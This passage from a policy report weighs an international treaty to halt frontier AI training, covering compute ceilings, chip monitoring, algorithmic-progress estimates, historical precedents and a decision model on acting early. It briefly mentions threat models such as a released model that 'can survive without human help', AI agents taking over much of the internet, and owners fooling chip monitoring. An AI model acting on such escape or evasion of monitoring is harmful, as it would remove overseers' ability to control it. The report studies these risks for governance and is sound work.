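| Keeping AI chips outside monitored sites | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The chip limit therefore makes it impractical to train a banned model on unmonitored hardware.

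These limits are low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the draft's limit and the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and better methods will let developers do more with the same compute.

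Each government would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, register them and gather them in declared sites. Inspectors there would check that the chips were running existing models or doing permitted training. If the inspectors could not tell, the owners would have to switch the chips off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that helps people train models outside the monitored sites, or that makes AI chips more efficient.

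Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips together, because they are then easier to "surveil and disable if necessary". In 1946 the Soviet Union objected that inspectors would learn where to bomb. That objection is weaker for data centres, because intelligence agencies can already find the largest ones from their size and power use. A treaty register would mostly reveal the smaller ones.

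### Why training is easier to stop than use

A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a foreign government.

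Governments need to monitor a limited number of large sites before a dangerous model exists, but afterwards they need to monitor every small cluster that could run it and worry about copies taken before monitoring began. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His definition covers any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

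### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked hardware | Owners learn to fool the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones | |
| Thresholds that stop working | | Developers can train across many small sites; research limits fail | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need much less training compute |
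| Dangerous models that already exist | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help |
| Lost political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; the world's balance of power changes | |

The last column consists of knowledge and software. Nobody can withdraw a better training method once it is widely known, or a file once thousands of people have copied it, as American officials found with encryption. Chips are physical, so a determined government could in principle collect them. Barnett is more pessimistic about this in his text than in his rating, writing that widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible".

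Three of the four reversible pathways are political. Moscow rejected foreign inspectors in 1946 and again in 1970, yet the START treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections of nuclear sites within a few years. Political refusal also prevents a halt today. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will is missing. If they are right, political refusal is the only current obstacle, and it is the kind that would be easiest to reverse.

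The pathways also make one another worse. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model on fewer chips, governments would have to track smaller clusters. That would require more intrusive inspections, which states would have more reason to refuse. Barnett does not estimate how likely any of this is, so his ratings indicate which losses would be permanent but not which to expect first.

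### How long a compute ceiling would last

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute that developers need for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

t = ln F / ln g

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. If better methods cut that a thousandfold, it would take 10^24 FLOP, the most the treaty allows anyone to use, and sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in two years. The thousandfold cut would take 6.3 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 1.7 years if it fell by a factor of 60 each year.

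Barnett's range for algorithmic progress is 3× to 60× per year. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and the higher one from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess in between.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed (range) | Time for a thousandfold fall (range) |
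|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 6.3 years (1.7 to 17) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3 years (1.8 to 10) |
| MIRI, forecast for the next year | 20 times (2 to 200) | 2.3 years (1.3 to 10) |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60 times | 1.7 years |

Governments could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but they would also have to shrink the clusters they left unmonitored. If the safe size fell threefold a year, the limit would drop from sixteen chips to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. At tenfold a year, it would reach a single chip in about fourteen months. The limit would have to start falling only once better methods had used up the original safety margin. Once it reached a single chip, governments would have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it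 would be wrong to try.

They restrict research to avoid this. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers have to work from published models, and companies often keep the training compute secret. One common method is to pick a level of capability and plot the least compute that anyone had used to reach it by each date, but the line may rest on only a handful of models. Epoch AI gives an example of how this can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 240 million, in a year.

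The main alternative is to fit a statistical model, but this often means assuming that every company has equally good methods at a given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

Even the choice of average can matter. Scher calculated a rate for each of several capability levels. The median was 16 times a year, while a mean weighted by his own judgement was 60. The top of Barnett's range is that weighted mean, which is three times the rate of about 20 that Scher expects.

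A deeper problem is that many studies measure how little compute developers need to match existing models, which they can do partly by distilling them. The "Secret Sauce" study found that the compute needed for modest capabilities had fallen by up to 8,000 times over the period it covered, whereas progress at the frontier had come mainly from using more compute. If governments halted training before anyone built a dangerous model, developers would have none to distil, so the fastest catch-up rates would probably exaggerate how quickly the ceiling would fail. Those rates would be more relevant if a company had already trained such a model and others were trying to copy it.

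Some of the gains also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. However, the experiment covered only pretraining, and its largest runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the treaty would allow.

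Other gains appear in full only in large training runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small runs and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. If most important advances are like this, a ceiling on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could not use these advances at the scale where they work best.

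*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this argument, in which capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stops growing. It also warns that researchers with fixed compute might learn to make much better use of small training runs. That would be the worst kind of progress for the treaty. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects dependence on scale to be only a small drag on AI-driven research, though this relies on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

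The newest data come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. In that case, the acceleration would be partly a one-off.

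Nobody has yet used these data to produce a better estimate of algorithmic progress. Under Epoch AI's range, the thousandfold fall could still take anywhere from less than two years to ten years.

### The latest indicators

Different organisations track different pathways, and some of the figures are much older than others.

| Pathway | Indicator | Latest value | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
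| Governments lose track of new chips | Share of the most advanced AI chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC | About 90 per cent (2025) | Scher and colleagues |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Share of the world's AI compute | United States about 75 per cent, China 15 per cent (July 2026) | UN scientific panel |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | AI chips smuggled into China | About 140,000 in 2024, but perhaps as few as 10,000 or several hundred thousand | CNAS |
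| Training across many small sites | Size of models trained over the internet | One has 72 billion parameters (2026) | Its developers, cited by Barnett |
| Algorithms keep improving | Yearly fall in compute needed | About 10 times, range 2 to 50 (2026) | Epoch AI |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Speed of AI progress at Anthropic, compared with its earlier pace | About 2 times, range 1.1 to 2.9 (October 2026) | METR |
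| Someone releases a dangerous model | Lag of the best open-weight model | About 3 months overall (December 2026); 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (October 2026) | Raschka; Epoch AI |
| Owners fool the monitoring | Time needed to develop secure monitoring tools on the chips themselves | 2 to 5 years (estimated in 2024) | CNAS, cited by Scher and colleagues |
| States refuse inspection | Public positions of governments | United States "totally rejects" global control of AI (September 2026) | The governments themselves |

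Even though chips are concentrated, a treaty could account for well over 90 per cent of the world's total and still miss enough to train a frontier model. A secret project needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the total, and the central estimate for smuggling in 2024 alone is more than the 100,000 chips at the top of Barnett's range for training such a model. This does not show that anyone could gather the smuggled chips in one hidden place.

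The figure for research automation is the most worrying and one of the hardest to check. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate drops from 2 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

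Monitoring tools are the one item in the table that should improve with time. Secure tools built into chips would let governments verify a halt remotely, with fewer inspectors. CNAS thought in 2024 that less secure versions might take only months to develop, but a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Until the tools are ready, monitoring a halt would depend on people at the sites. A government that waits for them might get a less intrusive treaty, but algorithms might improve faster than the tools do.

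### Can anyone see a point of no return coming?

Barnett concludes that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return", so governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer evidence. In his abstract, he claims only that it "may be difficult or impossible" to know. This more cautious claim is better because some of his pathways would give plenty of warning.

Chip production is the clearest case. Barnett acknowledges that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, so governments should notice a serious alternative to today's few factories years in advance. Open-weight releases give a shorter warning. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so governments could test a closed model to learn roughly what capabilities anyone might soon be able to download. They would have less time if a company released a frontier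 model's parameters or someone stole them.

Algorithmic progress is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that a steady threefold improvement each year would give ample warning that the treaty was becoming unstable, but progress is not always steady. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

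The best evidence for Barnett's view concerns dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for models that automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. Even months later and with access to internal data, METR could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so tests may not settle such questions soon.

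METR's findings also create a problem for Barnett's argument. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a dangerous one. If AI assistance has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, one could argue that such models already exist and that governments have passed a point he considers almost impossible to reverse. Elsewhere he uses a stricter test, whether a model can automate enough research to lead to a dangerous successor, and METR has not shown that any model can do this.

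The treaty is vulnerable even under the stricter test. It lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that these could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is much less secure now. A halt that began in 2027 might have to restrict how AI companies use their best models in research, which is the harder kind of restraint.

If a point of no return can't be seen, it may already have passed, so Barnett's advice to act early is strongest for measures that cost little or would be useful anyway. Most of his recommendations are of this kind. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, build location tracking into new ones, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, protect whistleblowers and exchange information with China. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips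 and let them rent computing power instead, which some would resent.

None of these steps stops anyone from training a model. They preserve the option to halt development later, and doubt about the timing is a much stronger reason to take them than to halt now.

### Other ways to restrain AI

Barnett shows how one kind of halt could become impossible, but governments might have other ways to halt development. He replies that slowing or steering AI would require much the same monitoring as stopping it. This is true of any agreement that rivals must be able to verify. He accepts that his analysis applies less to laws that rely on legal liability or company reports, which offer less assurance.

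One alternative is to limit pretraining loss instead of compute. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure when he published the company's data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that each company promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A better pretraining method would get around a compute ceiling but not a loss limit, because a company using it would reach the same loss with less compute.

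But loss also has a large gap. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in the reply *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If this also holds for closed models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

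Governments also have blunter powers. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, which forced the company to disable both. A government can evidently stop the use of a frontier model quickly while the model runs only on its developer's servers. The order did not last, since newer Fable models are now on sale. It also left the models in existence and did nothing about China. The United States could still halt most of the world's frontier development by ordering a few companies to stop, but it could not sustain the halt alone for long, because Chinese companies would catch up.

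### Who is making the argument

People who want a halt have a motive to believe both that it would work today and that it will soon be impossible. Barnett, Scher and their co-authors wanted a halt before they studied whether one was possible. Their treaty paper opens with a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, and it calls preventing this the only acceptable solution. Miotti, who also warns of a closing window, runs a group that campaigns for a ban.

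This is a good reason to check their claims against other people's figures. Most of the values in the table above come from groups that do not campaign for a halt, and they support the general direction of Barnett's argument. Algorithms are improving quickly, chips are reaching places where nobody tracks them, and AI is speeding up AI research. These values do not support any particular deadline, and Barnett does not offer one.

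### The price of limiting research

The research limits are the hardest part of the treaty to accept. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about them. The ban would cover research on more efficient chips, which save electricity but also make data centres easier to hide. Foreign officials would interview scientists about their work, and governments would punish those who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues admit that some of these powers could help an authoritarian government, though they think an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous.

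American courts might not allow the government to halt frontier AI development. A 1946 law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. A court might have settled the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

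In one respect, enforcement would be easier than it was for encryption, because frontier research needs expensive hardware as well as ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that only hundreds of them are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group might develop a new approach on ordinary computers. Governments would also learn much less from interviewing human researchers if AI systems were doing the research.

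Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify these sacrifices. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that a year or two of extra safety work would be enough, could reasonably reject them. A pause that short might not need limits on research anyway. Under a compute ceiling with no such limits, Epoch AI's best guess implies that the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of ten in the first year. A ceiling set low enough could allow for that, but over ten years the factor would be ten billion.

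## How well closing windows have been detected, and how to decide under doubt

People deciding whether to restrict AI research have to guess how long they will still be able to do so. Others have made the same kind of guess about earlier technologies. For each case, the table shows what the measure was, whose window it was, what closed it, which indicator people relied on and whether they judged correctly.

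| Measure | Whose window | What closed it | Main indicator | Was the judgement right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic weapons, 1944–46 | United States | The Soviet bomb project, if Stalin would ever have agreed | Estimated date of a Soviet bomb | Miss: the most probable date was almost four years late |
| Attack on China's nuclear plants, 1963–64 | United States | China's first test | Progress of the programme | Right about the test, wrong about its consequences |
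| Attack on Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Israel | Nothing, since Israel attacked first | Date the reactor would start | Doubtful: the raid may have prompted a weapons programme |
| Stopping an Iranian bomb, since 1992 | Israel and the United States | For Israel alone, a plant inside a mountain | Announced deadlines; breakout time | Deadlines passed without a bomb |
| Ban on MIRV tests, 1968–70 | United States and Soviet Union | American testing | Number of tests left | Right, though a ban was never likely |
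| Protecting American missile silos, 1976–83 | United States | Nothing at the predicted time | Calculated losses in a Soviet attack | False alarm, by about ten years |
| Limiting strong encryption, 1976–2000 | United States | Free software and foreign products | A new telephone device; counts of foreign products | Right about the outcome, much too early about ordinary users |
| Pause on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists | Commercial competition, after the pause | Their own knowledge of the new methods | In time, but the danger was much smaller than they feared |
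| Ban on bombing from the air, 1899–1907 | States at The Hague | Better aircraft | Expected progress in airships | Right, but they let the ban expire |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Parties to a UN convention | Nothing, since they agreed in time | Lasers on the market | In time, though few armies may have wanted the weapon |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | Parties to the same convention | Use in war, for a ban before use | Calls with a deadline | Right about a ban before use; limits are still possible |
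| AI safety laws by April 2026 | American legislators | Nothing by the deadline | Test scores | False alarm about laws, nearly right about cyberattacks |
| Preventing mirror bacteria | Scientists and funders | Still open | Expert estimates of ten years or more | Unknown |
| Slowing AI without a treaty | United States | Still open | Lag of Chinese models | Unknown |
| Halting frontier AI by treaty | United States and China | Still open, if they wanted to | Algorithmic progress; location of chips | Unknown |

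The last three windows are still open. Among the other twelve, the clearest miss is the CIA's failure to foresee the Soviet bomb, and the clearest false alarm is the window of vulnerability. With the Chinese bomb, MIRVs and aerial bombing, people saw the window closing and let it close, so better detection would have changed little.

The count of one clear miss is probably too low, though, because false alarms leave speeches and headlines behind, whereas people who fail to notice a closing window don't write about it. Israel's nuclear programme may be an example. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, American pressure on France and Norway, which supplied the programme, might have ended it at the outset. American intelligence recognised the reactor at Dimona only in 1960, more than two years after construction began. In 1985 West Germany's foreign intelligence service still had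 no proof that Israel had working bombs.

### Which indicators gave warning

Dated technical events gave the best warning when they came before the window closed and somebody knew roughly how long the next step would take. The schedule of American MIRV tests met both conditions. The start of the first Soviet reactor would have been nearly as useful if American analysts had known the date. Other events, such as the Soviet bomb test, came too late to give warning because they themselves closed the window.

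Tracking physical inputs gave mixed results. The Soviet calcium orders set a minimum for the planned size of the programme. The surveys of uranium ore recorded only the ore that geologists had found, so the maximum they seemed to set was unreliable. Counts of AI chips have the same weakness, because they can show that a country has at least a certain number but can't rule out hidden chips.

Counts of rival products came late. An American company began counting foreign encryption products in April 1993, within weeks of a memorandum in which the Defense Department said it was too late to stop their spread. A product has to exist before anyone can count it, and by then somebody is probably using it. The lag of open-weight AI models is a similarly late measure, because researchers can calculate it only after developers have released the models.

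Calculated balances looked precise but were only as reliable as their inputs. The window of vulnerability was based on a mistaken estimate of missile accuracy, and estimates of Iran's breakout time became much less dependable after inspectors lost track of the uranium.

Expert deadlines were the least reliable, partly because people often set them to make others hurry. Ehud Barak's warning about Iran's mountain plant was more reliable than most, probably because it concerned something specific that Iran was building.

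Few AI indicators resemble the MIRV tests. Most are test scores, calculated rates, comparisons between released models, or deadlines.

### The record of nuclear forecasts

A handful of famous cases can't show how often forecasts go wrong. The evidence is better for nuclear weapons, because governments wrote many estimates of one another's programmes and researchers have since checked them. The researchers disagree about the result.

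In a study published in 2014, the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 countries that may have tried to build nuclear weapons. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, cites Montgomery's 2010 count, in which the United States overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

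Montgomery and Mount put most of the blame on policy. American warnings about North Korea, for example, grew more ominous as relations got worse. But one of Montgomery's own examples shows that these forecasts are hard to judge, because a verdict of "overestimate" can change when more evidence comes out. In 2010 he doubted a 2002 American claim that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. That November North Korea showed visiting Americans a modern enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The 2002 claim may still have been exaggerated or premature.

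Alex Bollfrass searched American, British and German archives and got almost the opposite answer. He wrote on the political science website Good Authority that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

The results may differ partly because they counted different things. Montgomery gave each country one verdict, so a few bad years could decide it. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, so an agency that correctly reported every year that a country had no bomb would get many correct answers. Neither count shows which way a new forecast is likely to err.

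Forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread erred more consistently. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) found that most were too pessimistic, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. In 1963 President Kennedy saw a possibility that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Some of these forecasts may have been wrong because people acted on them. Fears like Kennedy's helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons.

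India's 1974 nuclear test shows how a miss can lead to a false alarm. Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, traces what British, American and West German analysts expected. In 1969 the British predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but its message to ministers had been not to worry. The British and Americans had assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test, analysts portrayed India as keener on weapons than it was; India did not test again until 1998.

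Bollfrass found that analysts usually judged a country's current capabilities well but predicted its future decisions badly. More secret information about intentions did not reliably help. He also found that analysts tended to exaggerate when they believed India was racing a rival, though he did not find this for Argentina. This is a reason to check forecasts about American and Chinese AI with particular care, because they often assume a race.

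Organisation mattered too. An American review of the failure in India found that each group of collectors assumed another was mainly responsible for finding hard evidence. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton gives a similar explanation for the 1940s. He thinks the United States tracked Germany's atomic programme well because General Groves controlled the whole effort, but tracked the Soviet programme badly because nobody had overall control of that work.

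Two habits of forecasters make their work harder to use. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains that analysts of Soviet forces sometimes shaded their estimates towards the worst plausible case, because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would lead only to excessive precautions. A policymaker who then adds a safety margin counts the same caution twice. Forecasters also make many claims that nobody can test. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* gives the example of a prediction about how other countries would respond to an action the United States never takes. Most claims about windows are also untestable, because they concern what a measure would have achieved.

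### How far nuclear history applies to AI

Six of the fifteen cases in the table concern nuclear weapons, and so does nearly all the systematic evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them also describe large differences between the two technologies. AI is software with many civilian uses, private companies lead its development, it changes faster, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face a common danger.

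Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear history is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which kinds of agreement have failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence, but the review was likely to reach that conclusion because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. People who found the comparison useless would seldom write such works.

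Nuclear history has a narrower use in judging windows. The thirty-one months between the first reactor and the first bomb were determined by physics and construction, so no such interval carries over to AI. Mistakes such as trusting a maximum based on poor searching may carry over.

The comparison also fits some stages of AI better than others. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. A frontier model in training fits this description, with chips in place of uranium. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's parameters has no direct nuclear parallel. Once a company has released the parameters, the history of encryption is probably a better guide.

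Even where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fits, it supports opposite advice about when to act. Hatz reviews two examples. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals will stay close behind whoever leads in AI, so leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives would allow too little time. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, which suggests that the window for an agreement may open late. But the 1968 treaty only restrained other countries, whereas the 1946 plans would have abolished the bomb. Nobody can tell from this one history which lesson applies more generally.

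### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, thinking of wild land, explained why people who expect to learn more should be slower to do what they cannot undo. Claude Henry explained this separately the same year.

Suppose that building on a valley is worth 10 and can't be undone. Leaving it wild is worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, and the developer will learn which in a year. If the developer had to make a final choice today, building would be better, because leaving the valley wild is worth 9 on average. Waiting a year is worth 14 on average, minus whatever is lost by the delay, because the developer can then build if the wild valley is worth 0 and leave it alone if it is worth 18.

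Waiting has this value only if the answer arrives while people can still act on it. Both sides of an argument about a dangerous technology can also use it to support their case. Nobody can recall a released model or a mirror bacterium, which is a reason to hold back. But restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Researchers leave the field, firms and officials come to depend on the rules, and patients die for lack of a drug that the rules delayed. So the decision requires comparing the harm from wrongly going ahead with the harm from wrongly restricting, and asking how soon better evidence will come, rather than just pointing out that one mistake is irreversible.

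### A worked example

The following model is original to this report and uses invented numbers. A technology is dangerous with probability p = 0.1. If it is dangerous and nobody acts in time, the loss is L = 100. A measure that costs K = 5 removes the danger completely. People who wait will learn whether the danger is real, but with probability h = 0.2 the window will have closed by then.

Never acting costs pL = 10 on average, so acting now for 5 looks sensible. But the average cost of waiting is

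p[(1 − h)K + hL] = 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) = 2.4

Waiting is cheaper because nine times out of ten there is no danger, so nobody has to pay for the measure. It stays cheaper until h reaches about 0.47.

Suppose that an option-preserving measure, such as registering equipment or training inspectors, cuts h to 0.05. The average cost of waiting falls to 0.975, a saving of 1.425. If the measure costs less than this saving, taking it and then waiting beats both acting now and waiting without it.

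All this assumes that people recognise a real danger when they have the evidence. If they miss it with probability m, the cost of waiting becomes

p[(1 − h)((1 − m)K + mL) + hL]

Acting now costs 5 in every row of the table. The figures exclude what people spend to reduce h or m.

| Chance that the window closes first (h) | Share of real dangers missed (m) | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
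| 0.2 | None | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | None | 0.975 |
| 0.2 | Half | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | Half | 5.49 |
| 0.2 | A tenth | 3.16 |

If people miss half of the real dangers, acting now is better than waiting. Keeping the window open longer lowers the loss from waiting by only 0.71, which still leaves it higher than the loss from acting, because a longer window is of little use if nobody notices when to act. Reducing the misses from half to a tenth lowers the loss from waiting by 3.04, more than four times as much.

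Even after seeing internal data, METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's AI models had crossed a warning threshold. If such uncertainty is typical, money for better measurement may do more good than money for keeping options open.

### What the model leaves out

People who wait can also mistake a harmless case for a dangerous one. If they did so in a fifth of the harmless cases and then adopted the measure, the loss from waiting would rise by another 0.72. That increase is bearable if the measure is a minor rule, but would not be if it were a preventive war.

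They can misjudge the window as well. Someone who thinks h is 0.5 will expect an average loss of 5.25 from waiting and 5 from acting now, and so will act now. If h is really 0.2, that false alarm adds 2.6 to the average loss. Someone who thinks h is 0.2 when it is really 0.8 will wait, and the average loss will be 8.1 instead of 5. With these numbers the two mistakes are about equally bad, so there is little reason to adopt a general rule of leaning towards urgency or against it.

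The model does not include rivals. Israel's raid on Osirak may have given Iraq a reason to want a bomb, and a country that slows its AI research might reassure its rival or encourage it to speed up. According to the CIA, American analysts almost never considered that Soviet plans might partly be a response to American ones. The model has the same flaw because it treats p and h as fixed.

The probabilities are in dispute. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. In the first version of the model, acting now is better if p is above about 0.21. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold falls to about 0.025. People who agree on the reasoning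 can therefore reach opposite decisions if they choose different values for p or the loss, and someone who gives extinction a nearly unlimited loss will always want to act now, whatever the drawbacks.

Experts are also too sure of their estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence, though two minutes of training helped. A single forecast can't reveal overconfidence, since a general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning and then loses may just have been unlucky. A sensible precaution is to run the calculation with a range of estimates and see whether the decision changes.

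### Preparing society for the harm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) prioritise resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on aligning models or restricting access to them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

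In the model, resilience reduces the loss, L. Faster software repairs, hospitals that can work without their computers, and spare vaccine manufacturing capacity would all do this. If L falls from 100 to 50, and people still miss half of the real dangers, the average loss from waiting drops from 6.2 to 3.2, which is lower than the average loss from acting now. The best argument for resilience is that it helps even when nobody saw the danger coming or knew when the window would close.

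Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. They give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They also want early warning of AI that automates AI research, and they plan to look for it by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that the earlier essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That says little about whether it is true. A better reply is that some harms leave no time to adapt. Societies learned to live with computer viruses because there were many of them and each did limited damage. If mirror bacteria spread as the 38 scientists fear, or if AI agents took over much of the internet as Amodei warned in September, the first occasion might be the only one.

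The argument for resilience also has an internal difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues believe that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects. But hospitals, software companies and governments would have to change to become resilient, so the same slowness would delay the defence. It would also delay many of the harms, since a company has to reorganise before AI can replace its staff. It would delay an attacker much less, since an attacker doesn't need anyone else to reorganise.

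### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Governments or companies can take a middle course by agreeing in advance which evidence will trigger which measure. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still sign such an agreement, because each side may expect the evidence to prove it right. The agreement also saves time, because nobody has to start negotiating after the evidence arrives.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a commitment of this kind. If a member reported serious Iranian violations, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite objections from Russia and China.

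The procedure did not make anyone act promptly. Iran had openly exceeded the agreement's limits since 2019, but the three governments did not act until shortly before their right to restore the sanctions expired in October 2025. By the time they acted, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

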